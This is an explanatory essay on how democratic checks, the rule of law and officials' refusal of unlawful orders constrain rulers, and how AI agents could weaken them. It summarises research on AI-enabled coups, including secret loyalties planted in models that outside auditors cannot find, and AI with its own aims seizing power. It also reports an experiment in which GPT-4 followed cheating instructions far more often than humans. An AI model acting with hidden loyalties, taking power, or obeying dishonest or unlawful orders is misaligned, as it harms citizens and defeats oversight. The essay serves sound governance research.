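# How Democratic Institutions, Rights and the Rule of Law Constrain Advanced AI

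## What a liberal-democratic order consists of

Liberal democracy is a form of government in which voters choose their rulers in free elections, while individual rights, independent courts and a division of powers limit what those rulers may do in office. Most of these limits predate computers, and their designers had human officials in mind, such as a minister who signs an order, a clerk who processes it and a judge who reviews it. Advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) can now do part of that work. Governments use AI to decide cases and watch people, a handful of companies build the strongest systems, and both governments and companies use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own with software tools. Whether the old limits still hold in these settings depends on what each limit is and whom it binds.

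### Elections, law and rights

Liberal democracy combines democracy, the rule of law and individual rights, which can exist separately. Free elections make a country democratic. Under the rule of law, public, general and stable rules bind everyone, including rulers, and independent courts apply them. In a rights-based legal order, individuals hold rights that they can enforce in court, even against a majority.

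El Salvador shows that a country can have elections without the rule of law. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019 in a competitive election. In the spring of 2020, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court barred his government from detaining people for breaking the pandemic lockdown unless the law allowed it, and he announced that he would not comply. A year later his party, which voters had just given a large majority in the legislature, dismissed the chamber's five judges.

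Hong Kong under British rule had the rule of law but little democracy. London appointed the governor, and the territory held no direct elections to its legislature until 1991. Yet common-law courts settled disputes under published rules, and a resident could sue the government and win.

Orderly law can also exist without rights. The usual examples are American slave law and South African apartheid law, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016). Officials could draft such statutes well and apply them evenly, and the statutes were still deeply unjust. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1998) traced modern democracies to separate democratic, liberal and republican traditions. The liberal idea is that no power, above all the state, may violate certain rights, and the republican idea is that people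 who hold public office are strictly subject to law. He thought the traditions partly contradict one another. If a parliament with solid public support votes to close a newspaper, the vote may be fully democratic, and the publisher's only protection is a right that a court will enforce against the majority.

### What the rule of law requires

The best-known account of the rule of law is by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out eight requirements in the 1960s. Rules should be general, public, prospective (so that nobody is punished for an act that was lawful at the time), clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable. The eighth requirement, which Fuller called congruence, is that officials apply the rules as announced. An agency that uses unpublished software to decide claims struggles to meet at least the publicity and congruence requirements, because nobody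 outside the agency can compare the announced rule with the one the software applies.

Fuller's list concerns the form of law, but he believed that form has some moral force. Even perverted regimes, he wrote, hesitate to write their cruelties into law. He was also willing to say that a dictatorship had no law if its judges disregarded its own statutes and its rulers used retroactive decrees to legalize every illegal act.

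In 1977, Joseph Raz deliberately defined the rule of law narrowly. He compared it, as a virtue of law, to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well. His account included institutions such as independent courts and fair hearings, but left out democracy, human rights and social justice. He argued that including them would turn one virtue of a legal system into "a complete social philosophy".

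Tom Bingham, once Britain's senior law lord, disagreed, and his 2010 list of eight principles includes the protection of fundamental human rights. In his view, a state that "savagely represses or persecutes sections of its people" does not observe the rule of law, even if its officials scrupulously follow the statutes that authorise the persecution. The two lists still overlap greatly in practice. The Accountability Round Table, an Australian civic group, compared them and found that both include the principle that laws should be relatively stable, prospective, open, clear and general. The qualifier "relatively" is needed because even Fuller accepted that some retrospective laws are justified.

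The dispute affects how one describes a failure. If a government used AI to track a religious minority under a clear, published statute, Bingham would call that a breach of the rule of law, while Raz would say that the state had kept the rule of law but violated human rights. Raz's narrower usage makes it easier to identify which limit failed, without making the wrong any less serious.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argued that Fuller's list needs a matching list of procedures. He was thinking of detainees whose lawyers were demanding hearings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one such list: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to be present and challenge the evidence, and reasons that respond to what both sides presented. Lawyers call much of this due process, which is the right to notice, reasons and a fair hearing before or after the state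 takes something from a person.

All of these accounts differ from what theorists call rule *by* law, in which the state uses law to control its citizens but never lets them use it to control the state. The same entry suggests looking at who bears the obligations, which fall on ruler and ruled alike under the rule of law but almost entirely on the ruled under rule by law. Modern China is a common example of rule by law.

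### Who answers to whom

Accountability puts these ideas into practice. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines it as de facto constraints on a government's use of political power, through demands that it justify its actions (answerability) and through possible sanctions (enforcement). Some institutions provide only one of the two.

Vertical accountability is voters' control of the government through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability is control of one public body by another, such as a court, a legislature, an auditor or an ombudsman. The press and civil society exercise a third kind, called diagonal accountability. A newspaper can reveal that a minister made an unlawful decision, but it can't fine the minister or annul the decision, so diagonal accountability works only if voters, legislators or judges act on the information.

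A body can hold legal powers and never use them. O'Donnell (2001) therefore limited horizontal accountability to agencies that have legal authority and are in fact willing and able to act on it, through measures ranging from routine oversight to criminal penalties and impeachment. Lührmann and colleagues apply the same caution when measuring judicial oversight. Two of their four indicators cover the independence of judges, and the other two cover whether the government complies with court rulings.

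The kinds of accountability also develop at different times. In South Africa's exit from apartheid, Lührmann and colleagues find that horizontal accountability improved from 1984, as the regime attempted reforms from above. Diagonal accountability began to rise only in 1990, after the release of political prisoners, and vertical accountability scored higher only after the 1994 elections. A country can therefore be strong in one kind and weak in another, and this can also happen when accountability is declining.

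### Governments, companies and AI agents

All of this concerns governments, and in most democracies constitutional rights mainly do too. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech against public authorities, so a private company that deletes a customer's post does not violate it. There are exceptions. The American ban on slavery binds private persons, South Africa's constitution extends some rights to private relationships, and German courts interpret private law in light of constitutional rights.

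Legal thought has long presumed that an ordinary person may do anything the law does not expressly prohibit. The state and its officials, by contrast, may need express legal authorisation to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A company starts with the same freedom as a private person. The law constrains it mainly through statutes (such as a privacy act with fines), contracts in which a customer limits what the seller or buyer may do, and liability, when someone harmed by a product sues for damages. These constraints can be powerful, but a legislature has to pass the statute, a customer needs enough bargaining power to insist on the clause, and a victim has to prove who caused the harm.

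AI therefore presents three different things to constrain, and a limit that works on one may miss another.

- **A government that uses AI.** If a welfare office lets software stop a payment, the decision is still the state's. Constitutional rights, judicial review and elections all apply, at least in principle.
- **A company that develops or sells AI.** This includes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their customers did not elect them, and constitutional rights mostly do not bind them, so statute, contract and liability carry the load.
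- **An AI agent that acts for either.** The agent holds no office and owns nothing. Nobody can vote it out, fine it or send it to prison. Legal pressure has to fall on the people and organisations that build and deploy it, or else engineers have to build the limit into the agent.

When a government agency buys decision software, a private vendor has already made choices about how the agency will decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the worries that automation raises for the rule of law. AI agents also challenge a more basic assumption in rule-of-law thinking, that there is always a person to interpret and apply the law. According to an old comparison, law can no more rule without human assistance than a cannon can fire without a gunner, though the same entry acknowledges that AI may complicate this point.

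### Four conditions of a working check

A check is any person or body able to stop, reverse or punish a use of power by someone else. Whether it works comes down to four conditions:

1. Someone learns of the abuse.
2. That person or body, or one they can turn to, has authority to stop it.
3. The check acts in time.
4. The people who receive the order obey it.

This test is original to this report but borrows from the definitions above. Answerability requires information, enforcement requires authority, and O'Donnell's "willing and able" covers part of the rest. Neither his definition nor that of Lührmann and colleagues mentions time. The test makes time a separate condition because a correct ruling that comes after the damage may not undo any of it, and software can do a great deal of damage before a court convenes.

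Suppose the police hold a man without charge. His sister notices that he is missing and finds out where he is. Her lawyer asks a judge for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes the jailer bring the prisoner to court and justify the detention. The judge has jurisdiction, hears the case within days, finds no lawful ground for the detention and orders the man's release, and the jailer lets him go. If any one of these steps fails, the man stays in his cell, however well the others work. A secret prison would keep his sister from finding him, and a statute that takes such cases away from judges would keep the court from hearing his.

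In practice, checks fail at different points. The United States began bringing prisoners to Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. The camp was widely known, and critics soon called it a legal black hole, but the government disputed that American courts had any authority there, and Congress passed two statutes to keep the cases out of ordinary courts. The Supreme Court did not hold that the detainees had a constitutional right to challenge their detention until *Boumediene v. Bush* in June 2008. A man who arrived in the first months had waited six years for the Court to confirm that right. In El Salvador in 2020, only the last condition failed. The chamber learned of the detentions, had authority and ruled within weeks, but the president refused to comply. Judges command no troops, so why rulers usually obey them needs a separate explanation.

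### Liberal democracy in 2026

The most detailed count of liberal democracies comes from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which asks several country experts to score each of hundreds of political features. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes a country as an electoral democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory suffrage, freedom of expression and freedom of association. A liberal democracy must also have courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

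By that standard, there were 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 45 in 2009. Liberal democracies now hold 7% of the world's population, down from 17% in 2005. The number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56 between 2009 and 2025, but Nord and colleagues warn against reading this as good news because it reflects established democracies losing their liberal features. Across all regime types, they find 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. They now classify El Salvador as an electoral autocracy.

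Nine of the 31 liberal democracies could instead be electoral democracies, and ten electoral democracies could be liberal ones, so the true number of liberal democracies might be anywhere from 22 to 41. The population figures also depend heavily on a few very large countries. In its note on the new data, V-Dem's steering committee observes that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015, which is much less alarming than the report's headlines suggest.

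The largest change of 2025 was in the United States, which lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. It is now one of ten electoral democracies, including Canada and the United Kingdom, that could belong in the higher class. Its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 liberal democracy index fell in a year from 0.75 to 0.57 (plausible range 0.51 to 0.62), ranking it 51st of 179 countries. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a steeper one-year fall.

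The institute's scores call for some caution because they are expert judgements, and experts who follow the same news may share the same errors. The CNN journalist Brian Stelter (2026) reported in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* that some American critics on the right dismiss the institute as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders. That complaint gives no reason to think any particular score is wrong. Stelter also noted that the United States still ranks far above most countries on freedom of expression.

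The fall was in horizontal and diagonal accountability. According to Nord and colleagues, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 to its lowest point in over a century, and the scores for civil rights and for freedom of expression and the media are at their lowest in 60 years. The electoral scores held steady, but V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 ratings of American elections still describe the 2024 vote.

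## Why rulers obey written limits, and how AI could change that

When Bukele ignored the Supreme Court in 2020, the judges could not make him comply. Judges rely on police officers, prison governors and ministers to carry out their rulings, and those people usually work for the government that lost the case. Yet governments in liberal democracies obey most rulings, including ones they hate. Political scientists have a fairly well-developed explanation, which is that a ruler who openly breaks the rules needs many people to cooperate, and they may refuse. Several writers on AI think the same explanation is a reason to worry, and their argument has four premises.

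1. Rulers need the cooperation of many people: soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. That need is what gives legal limits their force.
3. Advanced AI can replace much of this cooperation.
4. AI systems will not refuse unlawful orders unless someone builds them to.

If all four hold, a constitution can lose much of its force without anyone amending a word of it.

### Parchment and ambition

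James Madison doubted that written limits could enforce themselves. In Federalist 48, a 1788 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, he asked whether it was enough to mark each branch's boundaries in the text and trust to "parchment barriers". He cited Virginia, where the legislature had kept deciding matters that belonged to the courts even though the state constitution declared that the legislative, executive and judicial powers should stay separate. He also cited Pennsylvania, where a council elected to review the state constitution found that the legislature had flagrantly violated it.

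Madison's remedy, in Federalist 51, was that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have a personal motive to do so. A senator who wants the Senate to stay powerful has a reason to oppose a president who tries to bypass it, even if the senator agrees with the policy. Madison called such devices "auxiliary precautions" because he thought the government's dependence on the people was the primary control.

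But the president might ignore the senator too. In Federalist 46, Madison estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that it would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, outnumbering it by at least sixteen to one. This calculation depended on armies being made up of people, so that the size of the population limited the size of the army. Madison put the limit at one person in a hundred.

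### What rulers owe their supporters

The number of people a ruler needs also affects how the ruler treats everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues call the smallest group whose support keeps a leader in office the winning coalition (*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*). A leader with a large coalition can't afford to bribe every member, and does better with policies that benefit the public. A leader with a small coalition spends less by giving its members private rewards and neglecting the rest of the country.

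Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives another reason why a ruler might want a check on their own power. Leaders recruit supporters with promises, then are tempted to break them once in power. Potential supporters expect this, so a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support. Accepting a body that can punish broken promises makes the promises believable and attracts more supporters. A ruler who could win and hold power without supporters would not have this reason to accept a check.

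### Weingast's coordination model

Even if a ruler needs the people's cooperation, the people may never manage to withhold it together. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the standard treatment of this problem, models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. The simplest version is a game with a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B, in which the ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power.

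1. The ruler moves first, and either respects everyone's rights or violates those of one or both groups, for instance by confiscating A's property.
2. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler or acquiesce, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge is costly whether or not it succeeds.
3. If both groups challenge, the ruler falls and the violation fails. If only one does, the ruler survives, keeps the property, and the challengers have paid for nothing.

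Suppose the ruler takes property only from A. To use invented numbers, A loses 3, and each group that joins a challenge loses 1. A would accept losing 1 to save 3, but the challenge works only if B joins too, and B has lost nothing. B therefore does not join, A expects this and does not challenge the ruler either, and the ruler keeps the property.

If the game repeats, B has a reason to defend A today, because otherwise A may not defend B tomorrow. But mutual defence is only one of several stable outcomes. In another, the ruler exploits A indefinitely and shares the proceeds with B. Citizens also disagree about what counts as a violation, so they struggle to settle on mutual defence on their own. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same public list of forbidden acts, so people who see the ruler commit one can expect others to react as well. Weingast calls limits self-enforcing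 when officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

His main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of local office, and the Tories, who gained from it, supported him. Charles's brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, many of James's officers deserted him, and he fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch could do again, such as suspending laws or levying taxes without Parliament's consent.

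El Salvador fits the model's bleaker outcome, because Bukele needed a great deal of cooperation to defy the court and got it. Dictators have also always depended on human soldiers and clerks. The need for cooperation therefore gives people the means to stop a ruler, but they often fail to use it. AI would remove this safeguard, which was never fully reliable.

The same logic applies inside the government. Dragu and Polborn look at administrators who must carry out an unlawful policy and wonder what their colleagues will do. If everyone knows the gist of a human rights law, and knows that everyone else knows it, the law can coordinate their expectations, so that those who refuse are less likely to be alone. Dragu and Polborn argue that simply publicising such laws can therefore make a government more likely to obey them. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional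 Stability, and the Rule of Law* that civil servants and police officers have less to gain from taking part in unlawful acts if they expect the next election to bring in a law-abiding government that will decline to enforce those acts.

### A worked example with AI staff

None of these incentives works on software. A clerk told to strike opposition voters off the register might refuse, stall, leak the order or resign, perhaps because she worries about her colleagues' opinion of her or a trial years later. An AI agent can't be put on trial or lose a pension, and it will decline the task only if its developers have trained it to decline such tasks.

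Some invented numbers show how quickly this could matter. Suppose that a ruler needs 60% of the state's normal enforcement capacity to carry out an unlawful order. AI supplies a share *a* of that capacity and always obeys, while a fraction *r* of the human staff refuse. The capacity left to the ruler is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

Without AI, if half the staff refuse, the ruler keeps only 50% of the capacity, less than the 60% the order requires, and the order fails. If AI supplies a fifth of the capacity and half the staff still refuse, the ruler has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the order goes through. More generally, refusal stops the order only if *r*, the share of staff who refuse, is greater than 0.4/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of capacity that AI supplies.

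| Share of capacity supplied by AI | Share of human staff who must refuse to stop the order |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | more than 40% |
| 20% | more than 50% |
| 40% | more than 67% |
| 50% | more than 80% |
| 60% or more | even unanimous refusal fails |

The middle rows matter as much as the last row because, in a coordination problem, people act when they expect enough others to act with them. A police officer who would join a refusal if he expected half the force to take part may well not join if it needs four-fifths to succeed. Human refusal could therefore stop working in practice well before AI's share reaches 60%.

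The example treats all units of capacity as interchangeable, which they aren't, and real thresholds vary a lot. A few battalions have been enough for some coups because the rest of the army stayed out. The assumption that the AI always obeys affects the result even more. If AI supplied 60% of the capacity and all of it refused, the ruler would have only 40% left even if every human obeyed. A developer's decision about how one model responds to illegal orders could then matter more than the consciences of the entire human staff.

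### A coup, a slow drift or a loss of interest

Writers who accept the general argument differ on how the loss of control would happen. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe the most sudden version. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and name three risk factors.

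- **Singular loyalties.** Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers in the middle of an international crisis. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A company's chief executive might order internal AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the one after, until an army buys the result.
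- **Exclusive access.** A handful of executives or officials could have far stronger AI than everyone else, and could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a more conventional power grab.

These three factors can reinforce one another. An AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive could plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access would make those loyalties hard for outside auditors to find. Forethought acknowledges that all three factors require much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model undetected would have been very difficult then. It argues that mature democracies rarely see coup attempts because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Fully autonomous weapons would bypass this check, which is Weingast's mechanism applied to soldiers.

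*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone plotting to take it from them. People influence these systems through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. A firm has to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a state has to keep its taxpayers reasonably productive. If companies and agencies replace people with AI one sensible decision at a time, this second kind of influence fades, and the explicit controls weaken along with it. The effects can also spread, since firms that no longer need workers may use their wealth to shape politics and culture.

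Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, voters might keep every formal power and still find that elections no longer change much.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. Some oil-rich states tend to neglect their citizens, which economists call the "resource curse", because a government funded by oil has less need of an educated, healthy, taxpaying public. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies, because both would lose their reason to invest in people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* makes a similar argument about the state. Governments currently benefit from healthy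 and contented citizens, who work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, governments would lose this self-interested reason to look after citizens and might cater to the companies.

In an interview recorded in December 2025, the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why anyone would give up the vote after generations of campaigning for it. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish elections. She imagined instead that parties would use AI systems from big technology companies to help pick candidates, who would then compete over the size of state handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. Nobody has tested this scenario against evidence, and it assumes that opposition parties, journalists and judges would be largely passive. But it is at least a coherent account of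 how vertical accountability could remain in law but stop working in practice.

### How much of the state can AI replace, and how soon?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute how quickly AI could bring about this change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a technology from adopting it, and expect adoption in high-stakes work to take decades. Factory owners took around forty years to get large gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many jobs to become jobs supervising AI, which would leave people in a position to object.

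*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the gradual scenarios rely, openly or tacitly, on uninterrupted technological progress.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most citizens will soon be economically irrelevant, but it's less reassuring about a particular police force or ministry. A ruler who wants to carry out one unlawful policy doesn't need to automate hospitals or building sites, and in the worked example the balance shifted once AI supplied a fifth of the enforcement capacity. Forethought also expects that war, or fear of falling behind a rival, could push armed forces to deploy AI before they have adequate safeguards. Procurement rules, budgets and unions could still slow adoption in police forces and ministries, and legislatures control much of the money. If adoption takes even ten years, there is time to write rules about whom government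 AI obeys.

Rulers with AI staff would still depend on some people. Data centres need electricity and engineers, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. With AI supplying 80% of enforcement capacity in the worked example, the order would fail if every human refused and more than a quarter of the AI stopped working. Technicians and suppliers might be able to shut down that much of it.

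This kind of dependence, however, involves far fewer people. A dozen executives who want to resist can coordinate more easily than a million civil servants. But a ruler can also buy off a dozen people, and selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) predicts that rulers with small coalitions will do so. The firms might ask for contracts or light regulation in return for cooperating, rather than protection for everyone else's rights. Some forms of resistance also work faster than others, since engineers who cut the power have an immediate effect, whereas a chip boycott leaves existing machines running for years.

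### Norway and the oil comparison

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. Its parliamentary government was more than eighty years old when drillers found a giant oil field in its waters in 1969. The state took a large share of the profits and saved much of the money in a public investment fund. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits annual spending from the fund to roughly its expected return. Norway remains one of the world's strongest liberal democracies. Most people conclude that institutions can survive oil money if they are strong before it arrives, which would be good news for other established democracies.

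Researchers also disagree about the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears in the data from around the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. A state that taxes AI firms heavily might come to resemble an oil state, but if the firms keep the money, the state may instead be weak compared with them.

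Norway's example is less informative about the other kinds of cooperation. Oil brought in revenue, but Norwegian governments still needed Norwegians to work as police officers and clerks, and in the rest of the economy. AI could replace government staff as well as the tax revenue.

Pensioners are another problem for the view that economic usefulness entirely explains rights. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to be old one day. Institutions can evidently protect people the state doesn't need. Nobody knows whether they would keep doing so if the state needed hardly anyone, since pensioners have so far always lived alongside a working majority with leverage of its own.

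### Can a ruler rely on obedient machines?

The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that strong states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and fear of punishment. An AI agent can only simulate loyalty and has nothing to fear, he argues, so it could break the law or act against the regime.

This objection is fair to raise against anyone who assumes that AI labour will be perfectly obedient, and it weakens the idea that a ruler could safely dismiss all human supporters. But a ruler needs obedience rather than loyalty, and perhaps only for the few days in which a coup succeeds or fails. Forethought considers the case in which the AI secretly has its own aims, and concludes that a coup might still succeed at first, with the AI seizing power from the plotters later. Citizens would gain nothing from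 that. An unreliable AI is a check on a ruler only if it refuses unlawful orders and carries out lawful ones.

Developers also face some pressure not to build AI that obeys blindly. Forethought expects strong demands that government and military AI follow the law, and says that such systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It worries that leaders will push for AI that is loyal to them, and that the right behaviour is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, for instance, two authorities may disagree about which orders are lawful.

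There are also reasons to expect resistance early on. Hadshar observes that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including most powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to a rival. Competition between AI companies could put similar systems in many hands, and AI tools could help large numbers of people coordinate, which Weingast's citizens find difficult. Hadshar added in Qureshi's interview that the same tools would help plotters coordinate. She also fears that events could move too fast for most people to work out what is happening. People's shared interest in stopping an abuse doesn't help them much if they learn of it too late.

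### Economic power before AI

Where economic power is concerned, Veitch rejects the assumption made so far that democracies have real control to lose. He quotes Karl Polanyi, who wrote in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that, in spite of universal suffrage, American voters were "powerless against owners", because the Constitution protected private property so strongly. On this view, a democracy that fails to restrain large AI companies is working as it always has. Veitch considers the objection that law can change, as it did in the 1990s when English courts and Parliament ended a husband's legal immunity for raping his wife. He answers that a comparable change for AI would mean giving up property rights and other basic parts of the legal system that sustain a capitalist economy.

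This is overstated as a general claim. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil under a statute Congress had passed two decades earlier, and in 1935 Congress gave most private-sector workers an enforceable right to bargain collectively. Both measures restrained owners without abolishing private property. Polanyi's own book describes how factory laws and trade unions developed as societies tried to protect themselves from markets. Veitch's claim that great inequality has coexisted with free elections is better supported.

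Congress passed the labour law of 1935 a year after strikes had shut down the port of San Francisco and much of the trucking in Minneapolis, and it cited industrial unrest in the text as a reason for acting. Workers won this legal limit on their employers partly because employers couldn't run the docks without them. A strike would do little harm to a dock run by AI and robots, so people who want legal limits on AI companies are in a stronger position to demand them before that automation takes place.

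## Refusal by officials, and AI systems built to obey the law

A ruler who depends on other people's cooperation is constrained by their ability to refuse unlawful orders, a check that few constitutions spell out. An official who receives such an order can disobey openly, or delay by asking for it in writing or sending it to the lawyers. She can resign, which delays the ruler and attracts attention, although her replacement may obey. She can also disclose the order to a court, a legislator or a journalist, at a risk that depends partly on whistleblower law.

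The same acts can frustrate a lawful government. If a party wins an election on a promise to cut a benefit, and parliament passes the cut, an official who delays the paperwork because she dislikes the policy is overriding the voters. Refusal is different because the law forbids the order, whatever the official thinks of the policy. Openness also matters, because a superior or a judge can correct an official who says no and gives her reasons, but not one who pretends the file is missing.

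### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. The martial law commander then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon needed to prevent 151 members from meeting and voting to end it. He sent soldiers and police to the Assembly building.

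Some of the people Yoon relied on did not cooperate. An officer who controlled the airspace over central Seoul withheld clearance from the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his commander had told him to go into the Assembly and pull the lawmakers out. He replied that his unit couldn't do it, and he told reinforcements to stop before the bridge leading there. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to help round people up. Hong did not help, and he told lawmakers about the call within days. Ryu Hyuk, a senior inspector at the justice ministry, resigned that night.

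Many others obeyed at least part of their orders. Police closed the gates, and lawmakers climbed over the fence. Special forces broke windows to get in while Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors. Shortly after 1 a.m., about two and a half hours after the broadcast, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at around 4:30 a.m.

The Constitutional Court's eight justices unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. They found that he had ordered commanders to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. They also said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

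Refusal helped end martial law by giving a body with the authority to end it time to act. The whole country already knew what was happening from Yoon's broadcast. Some of the testimony deserves caution, since officers who faced possible prosecution had reason to stress their reluctance. Still, the delays are hard to dispute, and they mattered because there was so little time to spare. Software that approved flights automatically would have cleared the helicopters in seconds.

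Officials can use their discretion to resist a president's unlawful orders, but they can also use it to shield a president from the law, as some did in the aftermath. On 3 January 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked investigators who had come to arrest Yoon with a court's warrant, and the investigators left after more than five hours. When they returned on 15 January, many of the guards stood aside.

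### Delegating dishonest work to people and to AI

Experiments can help show whether AI would hold back in the same way. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants reported the outcome of a die roll and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

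When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them. About three-quarters of those who had to write an explicit rule for each outcome were honest, compared with no more than 16% of those who only had to turn a dial between accuracy and profit, which didn't require them to spell out a lie.

The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and AI models. When an instruction called for complete cheating on the die roll, about 42% of the human agents complied, compared with about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a second task, under-reporting income for tax, the figures were about 26% and 61%. Adding a warning to the model's instructions reduced cheating most when it prohibited the specific act, and much less when it appealed to ethics in general. Even specific bans usually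 failed to stop all the cheating.

These results suggest that delegation to AI weakens refusal, because the person giving the order feels less need to hold back and the agent receiving it objects less often. But the human agents were strangers working online for small sums, with no boss to fear or career to protect, and misreporting a die roll isn't a crime, so the experiment doesn't show how often a tax inspector or a colonel would refuse. Developers have since replaced the models, which date from 2023 and 2024. How often a model complies results from its training, which its developer can change.

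### How law-following AI would work

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. A loyal agent acts for its principal (the person or organisation that gives it instructions), and sometimes the principal would benefit from a crime. A law-following AI refuses to commit it. What the paper calls an AI henchman breaks the law whenever the benefit to the principal exceeds the likely penalty. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

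They argue that the law should impose duties on the agent directly. They propose making it a "legal actor", a narrower status than legal personhood because a legal actor can owe duties without holding rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds working precedents for part of this idea. Spanish law lets people sue certain investment funds that have no legal personality, and British law supervises authorised unit trusts on similar terms. An AI agent could in principle have a fund set aside to pay its fines and a regulator that could suspend it.

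O'Keefe and colleagues use a hypothetical prison to show why they want such a duty. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner loses part of his sight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, that statute doesn't apply, because it covers only a "person". The prisoner then has nobody to sue for the same injury, because the medical staff are not liable when the agent deceived them, and the state in the example has immunity.

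The duty has an old basis in agency law, the rules for people who act on another's behalf. An employee or broker must follow only lawful instructions, and can't escape liability by saying the boss ordered it. The law developed on the assumption that every agent has its own legal obligations, which AI agents don't fit. Stricter rules apply in government. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear.

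O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional law and the central parts of criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), and don't want AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case for obedience is strongest when an agent exercises government power. They leave open exactly which laws agents should follow.

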